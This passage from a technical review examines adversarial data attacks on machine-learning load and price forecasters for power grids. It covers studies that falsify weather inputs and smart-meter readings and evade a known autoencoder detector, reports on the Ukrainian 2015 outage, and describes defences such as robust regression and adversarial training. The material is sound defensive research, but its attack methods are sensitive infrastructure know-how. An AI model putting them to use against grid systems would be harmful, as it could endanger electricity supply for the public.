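The reserve in this simulation was only 3 per cent of the load, or 240 MW for a load of 8,000 MW. That is about twice the average error of the unattacked forecasters, but only a quarter of the 1,000 MW by which the attack could lower the forecast. To withstand the sudden failure of a 1,500 MW plant, an operator would need about six times as much reserve, which would also cover most of the attack's error.

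The simulated operator also could not correct the schedule. A real operator would see the load running hundreds of megawatts above the forecast by early morning, and could start fast plants or buy power from neighbouring countries. The ramp violations are even harder to interpret. The published results include no count for clean forecasts, so some of the violations might have happened without an attack.

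Leaving out the transmission network probably understated the harm the attack could do. A follow-up by Chen, Tan and colleagues (2019), *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks*, scheduled power plants on 14-bus and 118-bus grids with limits on every line. Each load had its own forecast, and the attacker could falsify only some of them. An attacker who knew the grid looked for lines and plants close to their limits, chose a load near them, and raised or lowered its forecast, whichever was more likely to change the schedule.

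On the 14-bus grid, clean forecasts never led to load shedding. An attacker who knew the grid and altered temperature data by up to 5°F caused load shedding on more than 100 of 122 test days. Falsifying the forecast for a single load was enough on more than 40 days. Attackers who did not know the grid and chose loads at random also caused shedding, but had to falsify more forecasts. The installed plants could supply more than one and a half times the yearly peak, so the shortage resulted from the operator's choice of which plants to switch on. Line limits make such a mistake worse, because a full line cannot carry any more power from plants with spare capacity at its far end.

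The evidence from the 118-bus grid is much more limited, consisting of one day on which false forecasts for five or ten loads led to overloaded lines and load shedding. The simulations on both grids also kept the 3 per cent reserve and the fixed schedule, so the follow-up resolves only the objection about the missing network.

### Smart meters on a distribution feeder

A utility can forecast the load on a single feeder from customers' smart-meter readings, which gives an attacker many more inputs to alter. Zhou, Li and colleagues, in *Evaluating Resilience of Grid Load Predictions under Stealthy Adversarial Attacks*, simulated a feeder with 109 homes and businesses over one summer. They used an LSTM to forecast the next hour's total load from the previous 24 hours of meter readings and temperatures. The attacker could alter the readings from 30 per cent of the meters, each by up to 20 per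 cent.

Unlike Chen and colleagues, the Vanderbilt researchers ran a detector. It was an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its own input, and it flagged any meter whose reading differed from the reproduced value by more than the largest difference in the training data. When the researchers added random noise to the meter readings, the detector missed only 2 per cent of the altered meters. It missed 98 per cent in the simulated attack, where the attacker had a copy of both the detector and the forecaster. After each small step, the attacker ran the detector, dropped the changes it flagged and continued with the other meters.

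The operator replaced the readings of flagged meters with zeros, but this barely helped. The mean squared error of the forecast was 0.13 on clean data and 0.76 under the iterative attack. The error was 0.99 when the attacker only tried to push the forecast up, and 0.49 when the attacker only tried to push it down. The 0.76 is therefore not the worst case, since an attack free to push in either direction should do at least as well as one that only pushes up.

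*Online Testbed for Evaluating Vulnerability* (Neema, Volgyesi and colleagues, 2020), a joint project of Vanderbilt University and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a public testbed from the same line of work as these results. The testbed connects a simulator of distribution grids with tools for building neural networks, and stores every model and data set so that other researchers can repeat an experiment. The paper's case study compares three forecasters on clean data from a feeder that also has 109 loads, and includes no attacks.

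In that comparison, always forecasting the average load gave a mean squared error of 12.2, a plain feed-forward network 1.85 and an LSTM 0.11. The LSTM's error is close to the 0.13 that Zhou and colleagues measured, so the two papers probably use the same scale. If they do, the LSTM under the strongest attack was still more accurate than the plain network without an attack. Neither paper used the forecasts to make decisions about operating the feeder, so the effect of the errors on operation is unknown.

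Zhou, Canady and colleagues (2020) varied the number of altered meters in a second experiment on the same feeder, reported in *Overcoming Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Power Grid Load Predictions*. The error rose from 0.17 with 10 per cent of meters altered to 1.33 with 50 per cent. They also tried to repair the data with a method that leaves out random parts of the readings, uses the autoencoder to fill in whatever looks suspicious, and repeats this many times. Each hour, the method compares earlier forecasts with the actual load and adjusts how readily it replaces a reading.

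With 40 per cent of meters altered, the best setting reduced the error from 0.92 to 0.27, while other settings left it between 0.76 and 0.99. The attacks seem to have been designed to counter the fixed detector, not the random repair. The error of 0.538 with 30 per cent of meters altered matches what the first paper reported for a single-step attack, so the repair may not have been tested against the stronger iterative attack. The method also needs a trustworthy figure for the actual load. If the utility calculates that figure by adding up readings from the same smart meters, the attacker has falsified it as well.

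### Restoring power after a blackout

A wrong forecast matters more when there is little spare generation. Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, simulated the recovery of a 123-bus distribution feeder from a blackout. Local generators restart the feeder as four separate microgrids and reconnect customers in stages, following a plan based on forecast load. The plan fixes the output of most generators in advance. Only one generator in each microgrid can adjust to the difference between forecast and actual load, and after the first stage a ramp limit restricts how much its output can change.

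The forecasters used the previous 72 hours of load and weather data. The attack ranked the weather entries by their gradients and changed only the most influential, each within a cap. In a black-box setting the attacker can estimate those gradients from queries, as in the Swiss study. The results differed greatly between the microgrids:

| Microgrid | Altered entries needed | Stage that failed | Load left without power |
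|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none sufficed | none | 0% |
| 2 | 6 | third | 22% |
| 3 | 8 | third | 1% |
| 4 | 4 | second | 81% |

Projected gradient descent with 72 altered entries did about the same damage in microgrids 2 and 4 and none in the others. Chao and colleagues conclude that a few weather entries account for most of the vulnerability. That may be so, but the printed algorithm reselects the most influential entries at every step and keeps its earlier changes, so it can alter more entries than stated. The comparison also depends on how they restricted projected gradient descent, because an attack allowed to change every weather entry can do anything a sparse one can. The budget of 72 entries equals one weather variable over 72 hours, which suggests that projected gradient descent was confined to a single variable.

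The forecast errors behind these failures were small. In a run with eight altered entries, the plan assumed a load of 2,822 kW for microgrid 4 at the failed stage, and the actual load was 2,844 kW, a difference of 0.8 per cent. The differences in microgrids 2 and 3 were 0.3 and 0.4 per cent. The Swiss forecasters missed by about 1.5 per cent on average without any attack, and the load of a few streets is harder to predict than that of a whole country. Chao and colleagues assumed that the unattacked forecasts were accurate, so they did not test the plan against ordinary forecast errors. A plan with so little margin would probably fail often even without an attack.

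Demand just after a blackout is also unusually hard to predict, because heaters and refrigerators all start at once. In the study's load model, homes reconnected in the morning briefly draw 2.3 times their normal power. A small error in predicting that surge would be larger than an error of 22 kW.

The 81 per cent figure seems to count the failed stage and all later ones as lost, but an operator who found the microgrid 22 kW short could leave a few buildings disconnected and carry on. The simulation is therefore better evidence that restoration plans need a margin than that attackers can easily stop a recovery. Chao and colleagues propose creating this margin by having the fixed generators carry more of the load in the early stages, so that the adjustable one keeps some capacity free.

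### Price forecasts and factory schedules

Customers also act on forecasts. In demand response, a factory moves some of its electricity use to hours when power is cheap. In *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, Kortmann and Cramer (2026) attacked a neural network that forecasts the next day's 24 hourly prices on the German market. Its inputs are the previous day's prices, along with forecasts of load, wind and solar power. A second program uses the price forecast to schedule the factory's power use, within limits on storage and on how fast production can change.

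The attacker knew the network's weights and tried two strategies. One moved the price forecast as far as possible from the original. The other, the mirror attack, tried to swap the cheap and expensive hours. With $y_t$ as the original forecast for hour $t$ and $\mu$ as the day's average, it aimed for

$$\hat{y}_t = \mu - 3(y_t - \mu).$$

If the forecast is €60 in one hour and €100 in another, the average is €80 and the attacker's targets are €140 and €20. A factory that relied on the attacker's prices would move production into the more expensive hour.

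The mirror attack caused only a third to a half as much forecast error as the other attack, yet it cost the factory more. The reason is that the factory has to make the same amount every day. In the simplest version of the model, its total electricity use $\sum_t p_t$ is therefore fixed. If an attack adds the same amount $c$ to every price, the apparent cost of a schedule becomes

$$\sum_t (y_t + c)\,p_t = \sum_t y_t\,p_t + c\sum_t p_t.$$

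The last term is the same for every schedule, so it doesn't affect which one is cheapest. Only changes in the differences between hours matter. In *Mind the Intention*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) corrupt a forecaster's training data so that a trigger pattern in its later inputs produces a false forecast. They too found that forecast error is a poor measure of the damage to operations.

Kortmann and Cramer applied the mirror attack to models of four industrial processes for November 2024. The attack rate is the largest change to any input, in units of roughly one standard deviation of that input.

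| Process | Saving from demand response | Extra cost at rate 0.1 | Extra cost at rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | €81,000 | €2,900 | €60,400 |
| Chlorine | €9,000 | €600 | €8,000 |
| Aluminium | €305,000 | €16,800 | €401,500 |
| Hydrogen | €896,000 | €40,900 | €785,500 |

At a rate of 0.1, every factory kept more than 90 per cent of its savings. At a rate of 0.5, the aluminium plant would have done better to run steadily regardless of price. For a generic flexible factory, the attack was less effective in summer, when solar power gives prices a daily pattern that is hard to reverse.

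This is a demanding test because the attacker has full knowledge of the forecaster, but the mirror image is only a guess at what would hurt the factory most. Kortmann and Cramer acknowledge that an attack designed around the scheduling program could cost more. The harm is also milder than in the load-forecasting studies, because a false price changes which schedule looks cheapest but the factory can still carry out any schedule the program can choose. When a load forecast is false, the operator plans to supply the wrong amount of power, and the plan may be impossible to carry out.

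### What counted as undetected

All of these studies describe their attacks as hard to detect, but they mean different things by it.

| Study | Limit on the changes | Detector tested |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, and their follow-up | Each temperature by up to 4 or 5°F | None |
| Zhou and colleagues, and the repair study | 10 to 50 per cent of meters, each by up to 20 per cent | Autoencoder |
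| Chao and colleagues | A few weather entries, each within a cap | None |
| Kortmann and Cramer | Attack rate of up to 0.1 | None |

Only the Vanderbilt experiments included a detector, and the attacker had a copy of it. The results show that a fixed detector gives little protection once the attacker knows it, but they don't show how well it would work if it stayed secret.

Kortmann and Cramer set their limit by looking at plots of the altered inputs for one day in November. They judged that a person could easily notice the changes above a rate of 0.1, but did not test this on anyone. Their finding that demand response keeps most of its value depends on this limit, because the losses grow quickly beyond it. The Swiss attack would probably have exceeded it. If Swiss temperatures have a standard deviation of about 14°F over the year, a change of 4°F corresponds to a rate of almost 0.3. Chen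 and colleagues nevertheless considered their altered temperatures similar enough to the originals to escape notice.

Chao and colleagues argue that changing fewer entries makes an attack harder to detect, but the opposite could be true for weather data. Temperature changes gradually, so a false value for a single hour may stand out from its neighbours, whereas shifting the whole day by the same amount keeps the curve smooth. Kortmann and Cramer name sudden jumps in the wind forecast as the most obvious sign of their larger attacks.

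A utility could run simple checks that none of these studies tried. It could compare its weather feed with a second provider's, or with the temperatures measured the next day. It could also compare the load forecast with similar past days, as ISO New England already does with its neural network's output. On a system the size of Switzerland's, a forecast 1,000 MW below all of those days would stand out. An attacker could respond by making smaller changes or by altering both weather feeds. The damage still possible with these checks in place would be a better measure of the risk than the damage from an attack limited only by a cap.

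## Evidence from operating grids

The attacks described so far took place in simulations. Intruders have also broken into real power companies, and reports on those incidents describe what they did inside.

### The Ukrainian outage of 2015

On 23 December 2015, cyberattacks on three regional distribution companies in Ukraine cut off power to about 225,000 customers. According to SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), these were the first publicly acknowledged cyberattacks to cause power outages. SANS trains security specialists, and E-ISAC is the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing threat information.

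The intruders had entered the companies' networks more than six months earlier by emailing staff Office documents that installed malware. They stole passwords and used them to log in to the remote-access connection between the business network and the control network. Each company ran a different distribution management system, and the intruders learned to operate all three. During the attack, they locked operators out of their workstations and opened breakers through the same screens the operators used. They disconnected 30 substations at one company for three hours.

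The intruders also slowed recovery. They overwrote the firmware of the converters that pass commands to substation equipment, so nobody could close the breakers remotely. They wiped computers, scheduled backup power supplies to switch off, and flooded a call centre with thousands of calls. The companies restored service within hours by operating equipment manually.

SANS and E-ISAC attribute the outage to direct use of the control system and do not list falsified measurements among the elements of the attack. Insurance Journal (2016) quoted an expert who had helped compile an early account as saying that the attackers "sort of blinded them in every way possible". The later report says that operators lost their view of the grid because the intruders had wiped the computers that displayed it. Operators can see when a reading is missing, unlike when a reading is false but consistent.

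The report draws on public information and leaves several forensic questions open, so it can't rule out that somebody altered a reading. However, the intruders had little reason to do so, since they could already open the breakers.

Researchers who study attacks on data often cite the power outage in Ukraine as a real-world example. Zhang and colleagues cite it as evidence that the threat is real. *A robust support vector regression model for electric load forecasting* (Luo, Hong and colleagues, 2022) does the same, then simulates attacks on past load data. The outage is good evidence that intruders can reach a control network, but it involved no known attack on a state estimator or load forecaster.

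### The reported attack on a forecasting company in 2018

A second incident, a 2018 cyberattack on a major US provider of load forecasts, would be more relevant if it happened as described. Song and Wang (2025) report it in *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection*, but they don't name the company or cite a source, although they cite one for the Ukrainian outage in the same sentence. The paper is an unfinished draft with placeholder text for its conclusion. *Forecasting* (2020), a long review of forecasting methods, mentions a 2018 cyberattack on the "U.S. power grid" as a major incident of this type, but also gives no details.

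No primary report of such an attack is known. The closest match is an attack on Energy Services Group, a Massachusetts company that handles billing, scheduling and document exchange for pipeline operators and utilities. SC Media's *Cyberattack knocks Energy Services Group offline* quotes the company as saying that the attack caused an outage of its software on 29 March 2018. The only link to load forecasting is a press release from that June, in which the company listed forecasting among its products (Energy Services Group, 2018), so the match is a guess.

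Even if this was the incident, nothing suggests that anyone falsified a forecast. Sobczak (2018), in *Attack on natural gas network shows rising cyberthreat*, reported that people familiar with the response suspected ransomware, which locks data until the victim pays. At least five large energy companies cut their connections to the supplier. Some customers faced late bills, but gas and electricity kept flowing. The 2018 claim should therefore not count as a real case of data manipulation against a load forecaster.

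### Attacks that stopped forecasts or readings

A better documented attack on a forecasting system happened in Texas in March 2009, when an intruder disabled the energy forecast system of Energy Future Holdings, the parent of three large electric companies, for a day. Poulsen (2009), in *Ex-Employee Fingered in Texas Power Company Hack*, put the cost at more than $26,000 and reported that the FBI was investigating a former employee. Datamation's *Breached VPN Reveals Corporate Insecurity* quotes a company spokesperson as saying operations were never at risk.

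The low cost is a poor guide to the harm a false forecast could do. Staff know to replace a forecast that fails to arrive, perhaps with the previous day's or one based on similar past days, but they have no reason to replace a false forecast that arrives on time and looks plausible.

In March 2019, sPower, a US renewable energy company, repeatedly lost contact with a dozen wind and solar sites for five minutes at a time over 12 hours because of a denial-of-service attack, the kind that makes a system unavailable (Bonderud, 2019). The plants kept generating. At one reading every four seconds, a five-minute interruption loses about 75 readings from each meter, but it doesn't replace them with false ones.

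### No known adversarial example in service

There is no known public report of an adversarial example being used against a model that a grid operator was using, whether a learned estimator, a false-data detector or a load forecaster. The incidents above involved stolen passwords, destroyed data and blocked communications.

The lack of reports doesn't prove that no such attack has happened. Utilities may not publish incidents, and they may not recognise a small attack. A utility would notice errors as large as those in the Swiss simulation as soon as it compared the forecast with the actual load, but it might attribute a doubling of the usual error to unusual weather. To find the cause, it would need to compare its saved copy of the temperatures it received with the supplier's own records.

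Attackers also have easier options than falsifying data. Someone who can open breakers can cause an outage immediately, without having to wait for an operator to act on a false forecast and hope that no later check corrects the mistake. False data would suit an attacker who wanted to stay hidden, profit from electricity prices or wear out equipment slowly. Such an attacker would leave less evidence than the intruders in Ukraine did.

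### Which learned models operators use

Load forecasters are the clearest existing target. NYISO and ISO New England both forecast load by combining neural networks with another method. An attack computed on the neural network alone would therefore shift the final forecast less than it shifts the network's output, unless the other method reacted to the same false inputs in the same way.

There is much less evidence for learned estimators. The examples of machine learning at grid operators in Zhang and colleagues' 2023 paper mostly concern security assessment, which checks whether the grid would stay stable after a fault. Engineers in the European project iTesla built a decision-tree tool for this, and others tested a similar method on the Entergy system in New Orleans. The French transmission operator RTE was exploring machine learning for running its network. The learned state estimator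 that Zhang and colleagues mention comes from a research paper.

Anderson and colleagues found in 2024 that few, if any, machine-learning tools for contingency analysis had reached transmission control rooms. Neither work covers 2025 or 2026, and distribution utilities, which have more to gain from learned estimators, may have adopted them faster. On this evidence, an attacker today is more likely to find a neural load forecaster in service than a learned estimator.

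### The access that the simulations assume

Many of the simulated attacks on state estimation require the attacker to falsify several meter readings at once. The intruders in the Ukrainian grid came close to having that ability. Within a short time, they uploaded the same malicious firmware at many sites to the converters that sit between substation equipment and the control centre. That firmware disabled the converters, but different firmware could conceivably have altered readings on their way to the control centre.

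That would be harder, because the false values would have to fit the grid's electrical model at every scan, and the attacker would need to update them as the load changed. But the intruders in Ukraine had at least six months to study the companies' systems. They also benefited from weak security. SANS and E-ISAC report that remote access apparently required only a password and that nobody seems to have monitored the control network for unusual activity. Intruders would find it harder to study a company with better security for that long.

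An attack on a weather feed needs no access to the utility. *Internet of Predictable Things (IoPT) Framework to Increase Cyber-Physical System Resiliency* (2021) calls the weather-forecast provider an open target and says smart meters are exposed because of where they are installed. Its evidence is a simulation in which intensive false data raised the MAPE of a load forecast to about 8.5 per cent, not an incident or a security test of a provider.

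The attack on Energy Services Group shows how a single supplier can expose many customers. The company served more than 300 energy retailers, and the attack forced several large firms to disconnect within days. A weather service that sent false temperatures could affect many utilities in the same way, and they would have less reason to disconnect because the service would appear to work normally.

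The query attack of Chen and colleagues requires that the attacker can send a forecasting service made-up temperatures and see the resulting forecasts. If the service collects its own weather data, a customer cannot enter false values. If customers supply the temperatures, the attacker still needs an account and many queries. At 240 queries a step, as in the five-city example, ten steps take 2,400 queries for one day's forecast. An ordinary customer might ask for a new forecast once an hour, so the provider could easily notice the difference or cap requests. An attacker with a surrogate model avoids this problem but needs training data similar to the operator's.

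The US Department of Energy has funded work to defend forecasting data against attacks. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Assess the Impact and Evaluate the Response to Cybersecurity Issues (AIERCI)* (2018) describes a $3 million project, due to run from 2016 to 2020, to build a tool that detects and corrects manipulated forecasts of load and renewable power. It is unclear whether any operator adopted the tool.

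### From forecast to dispatch

A false forecast must pass through several further steps before it can leave customers without power, and most of the simulations left these steps out. The first step is the utility's choice of weather data. Suppose a utility buys temperature forecasts from three suppliers, who predict 50, 51 and 52°F, and uses the middle value. An attacker who controls one supplier can move the middle value by at most 1°F, however much they change that supplier's forecast. If the utility averages the three forecasts instead, a 4°F change to one of them moves the result by about 1.3°F, and a larger change moves it further.

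Staff can also compare the forecast with similar past days and override it. This works best against large errors and depends on people paying attention. The lapse at MISO in 2003 shows that they don't always.

Repeated forecasts limit how long an error lasts. ISO New England's 05:30 forecast is the first of the day, and a later one can use the morning's actual load. By then it is too late to start a large plant that needs a day's notice, but fast plants and imports are still available. Dispatch programs then work from the current state of the grid.

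Reserves cover any shortfall that fast plants cannot. Grid operators in North America must hold enough reserve to replace their largest single source of power. Suppose that source is a 1,500 MW plant and a false forecast leaves the operator 1,000 MW short. If fast plants supply 600 MW, the other 400 MW comes from the reserve, and no customer loses power. But only 1,100 MW of reserve remains, so if the large plant fails on the same day, the operator is 400 MW short. A successful attack may therefore cause no visible harm by itself but make an ordinary failure much more dangerous.

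Because of these safeguards, the simulated rates of load shedding are too high to use as estimates for a real grid. The simulations did not include all the safeguards together, so it is unknown how much lower the real rate would be. The safeguards protect mainly against false forecasts. A false state estimate feeds into dispatch within minutes, leaving much less time for human review.

### Official guidance

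Official guidance on AI now covers manipulated inputs, but mostly in general terms. In a 2024 assessment of AI in energy infrastructure, the US Department of Energy listed adversarial attacks on AI models as one of four categories of risk. In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies from several countries published principles for using AI in operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. The agencies warn that attackers can manipulate the data an AI system relies on, and they ask operators to keep people involved in decisions and to ensure that equipment stays safe if the AI fails. They don't specify how large a change in the inputs a model should withstand.

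Older security advice covers the access an attacker would need. SANS and E-ISAC recommend two-factor authentication, constant monitoring of the control network, and the removal of any remote connection whose risk outweighs its benefit. They also suggest that control software ask operators to confirm commands and limit each workstation to part of the grid. These measures would have made the Ukrainian attack harder and would also hinder anyone trying to falsify meter readings from inside the network.

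Network separation does less to protect load forecasts. After the 2018 attack on Energy Services Group, the American Gas Association reminded its members to separate critical pipeline equipment from the business networks used for scheduling and billing. It argued that this separation keeps gas flowing when a supplier's systems fail, although a security consultant told Sobczak that he often found control networks misconfigured to allow outside connections. But an electricity operator needs the load forecast to decide which plants to run, and the forecaster needs weather data from outside. Separating the networks doesn't stop false temperatures, because they can enter through a connection that the operator has deliberately left open.

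## Experiments with robust regression and adversarial training for load forecasters

Studies of attacks on load forecasters often treat poisoning of the load history and evasion at forecast time as one threat. The two are easy to confuse because a single false record of yesterday's load may distort today's forecast as an input and also corrupt a new model that engineers fit to it next year.

Robust regression limits how much false training records affect a model's weights, but a correctly fitted model still responds to a false temperature input. Adversarial training, like Bayesian learning, aims to make a model less sensitive to altered inputs, but it needs true past loads to train on.

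### Four models fitted to a false load history

In *Benchmarking robustness of load forecasting models under data integrity attacks*, Luo, Hong and Fang (2018) compared four types of model on public data from a 2012 forecasting competition. They multiplied randomly chosen loads by random factors, fitted each model to the altered history and forecast a year of load. Support vector regression, which ignores errors below a set tolerance, was the most robust. Multiple linear regression was a close second and a neural network was third. Fuzzy interaction regression, whose coefficients are ranges instead of single numbers, was the least robust. All four models failed when the attack was large.

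Ordinary linear regression fails because errors in the recorded loads carry over to its forecasts. If an attacker raises a random 30 per cent of the loads by an average of 50 per cent, the average recorded load is 15 per cent too high, and so are the forecasts.

Much of the later work starts from the competition's standard linear model, which predicts load from a long-term trend, the hour, weekday and month, and the temperature, its square and its cube. Luo and colleagues count 289 variables, including combinations such as temperature with hour. The model does not use past loads as inputs, so a false load history can harm it only by changing the weights it learns in training.

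### Limiting the pull of a false record

Under squared error, a record pulls on the fit in proportion to its residual $r$, the gap between the recorded and fitted load. A record that is wrong by 50 MW pulls fifty times as hard as one that is wrong by 1 MW. Absolute error gives every record the same pull. Huber's loss combines the two, and *Boundary Defense against Cyber Threat for Power System Operation* (2019) gives it as

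$$L_\psi(r) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}r^2 & |r| \le \psi, \\ \psi\left(|r| - \tfrac{1}{2}\psi\right) & |r| > \psi. \end{cases}$$

A data point's pull on the fit grows with its residual up to $\psi$ and then stays constant. *Defending Regression Learners Against Poisoning Attacks* (2020) gives this as the reason outliers distort the fit less.

Suppose a history contains five loads for the same hour and temperature: 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102 MW. An attacker changes the last one to 153. Least squares fits the mean, which rises from 100 to 110.2. Absolute error fits the median, which stays at 100, and Huber's loss with $\psi = 3$ gives 100.25. Changing the last load to 1,530 instead would raise the mean to 385.6 and leave the other two estimates unchanged. But if the attacker raises the three highest original loads by half, the median rises to 150, which is worse than the mean of 130.3.

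Even with a long history, the median becomes inaccurate before half of the records are false. If an attacker raises 40 per cent of the records well above the rest, the median of the whole set is at the 83rd percentile of the unaltered records, because $0.5/0.6 = 0.83$. For Gaussian errors, the forecast is then about one standard deviation too high. The blog post *robust regression models for load forecasting* (2018) presents a follow-up to the benchmark with three robust regression models. According to Luo and colleagues, these were more robust than the original four models, but none gave accurate forecasts under large attacks, especially once more than 40 per cent of the data were false.

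Jiao, Tang and colleagues, in *Ensuring Cyberattack-Resilient Load Forecasting with A Robust Statistical Method*, describe how to fit Huber's version by repeated weighting:

1. Fit the model by ordinary least squares.
2. Estimate the standard deviation of the errors as the median absolute residual divided by 0.6745.
3. Give full weight to records within 1.345 standard deviations of the fit, and less weight to the others the further away they are.
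4. Fit the model again with these weights, and repeat from step 2 until the coefficients settle.

On clean Gaussian data, this method is 95 per cent as efficient as least squares, so it needs about 5 per cent more data for the same precision. Its weakness is in step 2, where the weights start to fall at about twice the median absolute residual. A large attack increases that median, so the method tolerates larger errors when it should be stricter.

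Jiao and colleagues therefore gave less weight to a fixed share of records, those with the largest residuals. When the attack was large, their version had a much lower MAPE than the classic one. But somebody has to choose the share in advance, without knowing how many records are false. *Cyberattack-resilient load forecasting with adaptive robust regression* (Jiao, Tang and colleagues, 2022) presents a later method that trims records according to their residuals.

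Luo and colleagues kept support vector regression but weighted each record. They fitted a preliminary model by minimising absolute error and measured how far each record's absolute residual was from the median absolute residual. Dividing this distance by the median distance gives $u_i$, and the record's weight is $e^{-u_i}$. Because the median $u_i$ is 1, half of all records have a weight of at most 0.37, even in a clean history. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that honest records can get low weights. In tests where they falsified most of the load history, their model was still more accurate than the earlier robust regressions.

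### Estimating the false part of each record

Song and Wang look for outliers and fit the regression at the same time. They give each load $y_i$ an extra unknown $z_i$, the part of the record that is false, and solve

$$\min_{w,z}\ \frac{1}{2}\sum_i (r_i - z_i)^2 + \delta \sum_i \frac{|z_i|}{|r_i|}, \qquad r_i = y_i - x_i^{\top}w.$$

Dividing by $|r_i|$ keeps the penalty for treating a record as almost entirely false at about $\delta$, whatever its size. Without the division, the objective would be Huber's loss in another form, and a large false part would be penalized more than a small one. The program alternates between setting $z_i$ (to zero if $|r_i| \le \sqrt{\delta}$ and to $r_i - \delta/r_i$ otherwise) and adjusting the weights $w$ slightly.

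When the best $z_i$ is put back into the objective, the loss for $|r| > \sqrt{\delta}$ becomes $\delta - \delta^2/(2r^2)$, and a record's pull on the fit is $\delta^2/|r|^3$. With $\sqrt{\delta} = 3$ MW, a record that is wrong by 50 MW has a pull of 50 under squared error, 3 under Huber's loss and 0.0006 here. However, a bad first fit can make genuine records look false, and they then have almost no pull to correct it. Song and Wang reduce this risk by first fitting a smaller set of combined variables.

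They fitted the model to New England load data from 2013 and 2014 and tested it on 2015. On clean data, the MAPE averaged about 4 per cent over ten regional series, practically the same as for ordinary regression. They then raised or lowered up to 80 per cent of the past loads by random percentages. They conclude that their method makes forecasts much more robust, but show the results under attack only in charts.

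A regression method can stay accurate when most of the records are corrupted only if the corrupted records do not lie close to a single curve. Changing the loads by random percentages scatters the corrupted records, while the uncorrupted ones still lie close to one curve. If an attacker instead raised 80 per cent of the loads by exactly 30 per cent, the corrupted records would lie just as close to a different curve and outnumber the rest, so the regression would probably fit them.

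The false records in all of these tests were also chosen at random. An attacker could instead falsify nearly every record from very hot afternoons. These might be only 5 per cent of the history, but they would be most of the records that determine the forecast for the next heatwave. An attacker who plants a backdoor in a forecaster, as in the study by Chen, Xie and colleagues, also chooses which records to corrupt.

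### One round of adversarial training

Against altered inputs, adversarial training looks for the weights with the lowest worst-case error:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ \max_{\|\delta_n\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\left(f_\theta(u_n + \delta_n),\, y_n\right).$$

The maximum is the attacker's problem from the first section of this report, and the minimum is ordinary training. Each round has four steps:

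1. Take a batch of past inputs and the loads that followed.
2. Hold the weights fixed and compute an attack on each input, for example by projected gradient descent.
3. Calculate the model's error on the altered inputs, with the true loads as the right answers.
4. Change the weights slightly in the direction that lowers this error.

The next round needs new attacks because the weights have changed. If each attack takes ten gradient steps, a round needs about eleven gradient calculations instead of one. Step 4 treats the attack as a constant, although the worst attack depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the worst attack is unique and the program has found it. Stratigakos and Andrianesis (2025), in *Learning Data-Driven Uncertainty Set Partitions for Robust and Adaptive Energy Forecasting*, note that the program may not find the worst attack, but that the method still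 produces useful gradients.

For a linear forecaster with weights $w$, the worst case has an exact formula. The largest error within the budget is

$$|y - f(u)| + \varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|.$$

Adversarial training therefore penalises the sum of the absolute gradients, which is the quantity the attacker exploits. For the earlier forecaster with 24 temperature inputs, reducing each weight from 5 to 4 MW per degree lowers the effect of a one-degree attack from 120 to 96 MW. But if 5 MW per degree is the correct weight, the new forecast is $24 \times 10 \times 1 = 240$ MW too low on a day that really is 10 degrees hotter than average.

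### Training on attack templates

In *Enabling Cyberattack-Resilient Load Forecasting through Adversarial Machine Learning*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to one zone of the 2012 competition data. Their network forecasts the next day's average load from the 168 hourly loads of the past week, without weather inputs. Its MAPE was 7.6 per cent before any attack.

The experiments used three attack templates. A scaling attack multiplies several consecutive loads by the same factor, and a random attack does this to loads scattered over the week. A ramping attack gradually raises the loads and then lowers them again. For instance, a ramp of 4 per cent an hour over 12 hours makes the middle hours 20 per cent too high. False loads near the end of the week did the most damage.

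Tang and colleagues simplified the training by making the altered inputs once, from a template, before the first round. This procedure doesn't search for the worst case, so it solves an easier problem than the formula above. In a conference paper with the same title, they also tried scaling factors that varied at random within a range.

To choose the training settings, they tried many versions of each template and discarded any that raised the clean MAPE above 10 per cent. For each template, they kept the version that did best against attacks of its own type, and then compared the three survivors on all types. The limit ruled out most settings, as the results for doubling the most recent hours in the training inputs show:

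| Hours doubled | MAPE without an attack |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7.6% |
| 2 | 9.8% |
| 4 | 13.0% |
| 6 | 16.8% |
| 8 | 20.7% |
| 10 | 24.6% |

Even the selected setting, with two doubled hours, increased the error on clean data by 29 per cent in relative terms. Part of this increase may come from how Tang and colleagues trained the network. They describe training on both clean and altered data, but their formula for updating the weights contains only altered inputs. If the last two hours were doubled in every training input, the network would respond to true values as if they were unusually low.

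Tang and colleagues tested each network on the two attack templates absent from its training. All three networks beat the ordinary one by similar margins when the attack was strong, and did slightly worse when it was weak or absent. This is better evidence than a test on the training attack alone, but every template multiplies loads by some factor, and they tested no attacks computed against the finished networks. They also chose their settings on the same year of data they used for the final results, which probably makes those results look too good.

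They suggest using the robust network only after a detector raises an alarm, which would avoid the loss of accuracy on ordinary days. But an attack that gets past the detector would reach the unprotected network.

### Withholding inputs instead of altering them

An attacker who intercepts data can also block it, which is easier than sending plausible false values. Xu and Teng (2023), in *Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting*, studied this attack on four years of hourly data from a metropolitan area. Their network forecasts load from air pressure, cloud cover, humidity, temperature, wind direction, wind speed and the calendar. The attacker can block any of the six weather inputs but not the calendar, which the operator already knows.

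The operator fills each gap with a substitute value $c_i$, either zero or the input's average. Let $m_i$ be 1 if input $i$ arrives and 0 if the attacker blocks it. To push the forecast up with at most $\beta$ blocked inputs, the attacker solves

$$\max_{m}\ f\left(m \odot x + (1-m) \odot c\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i (1-m_i) \le \beta, \quad m_i \in \{0,1\},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry, and the calendar inputs always arrive. Pushing the forecast down is the same problem with a minimum. The network consists of rectified linear units, so the mixed-integer encoding that Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis used gives the exact answer. Xu and Teng need one binary variable for each of the 70 hidden units and one for each weather input.

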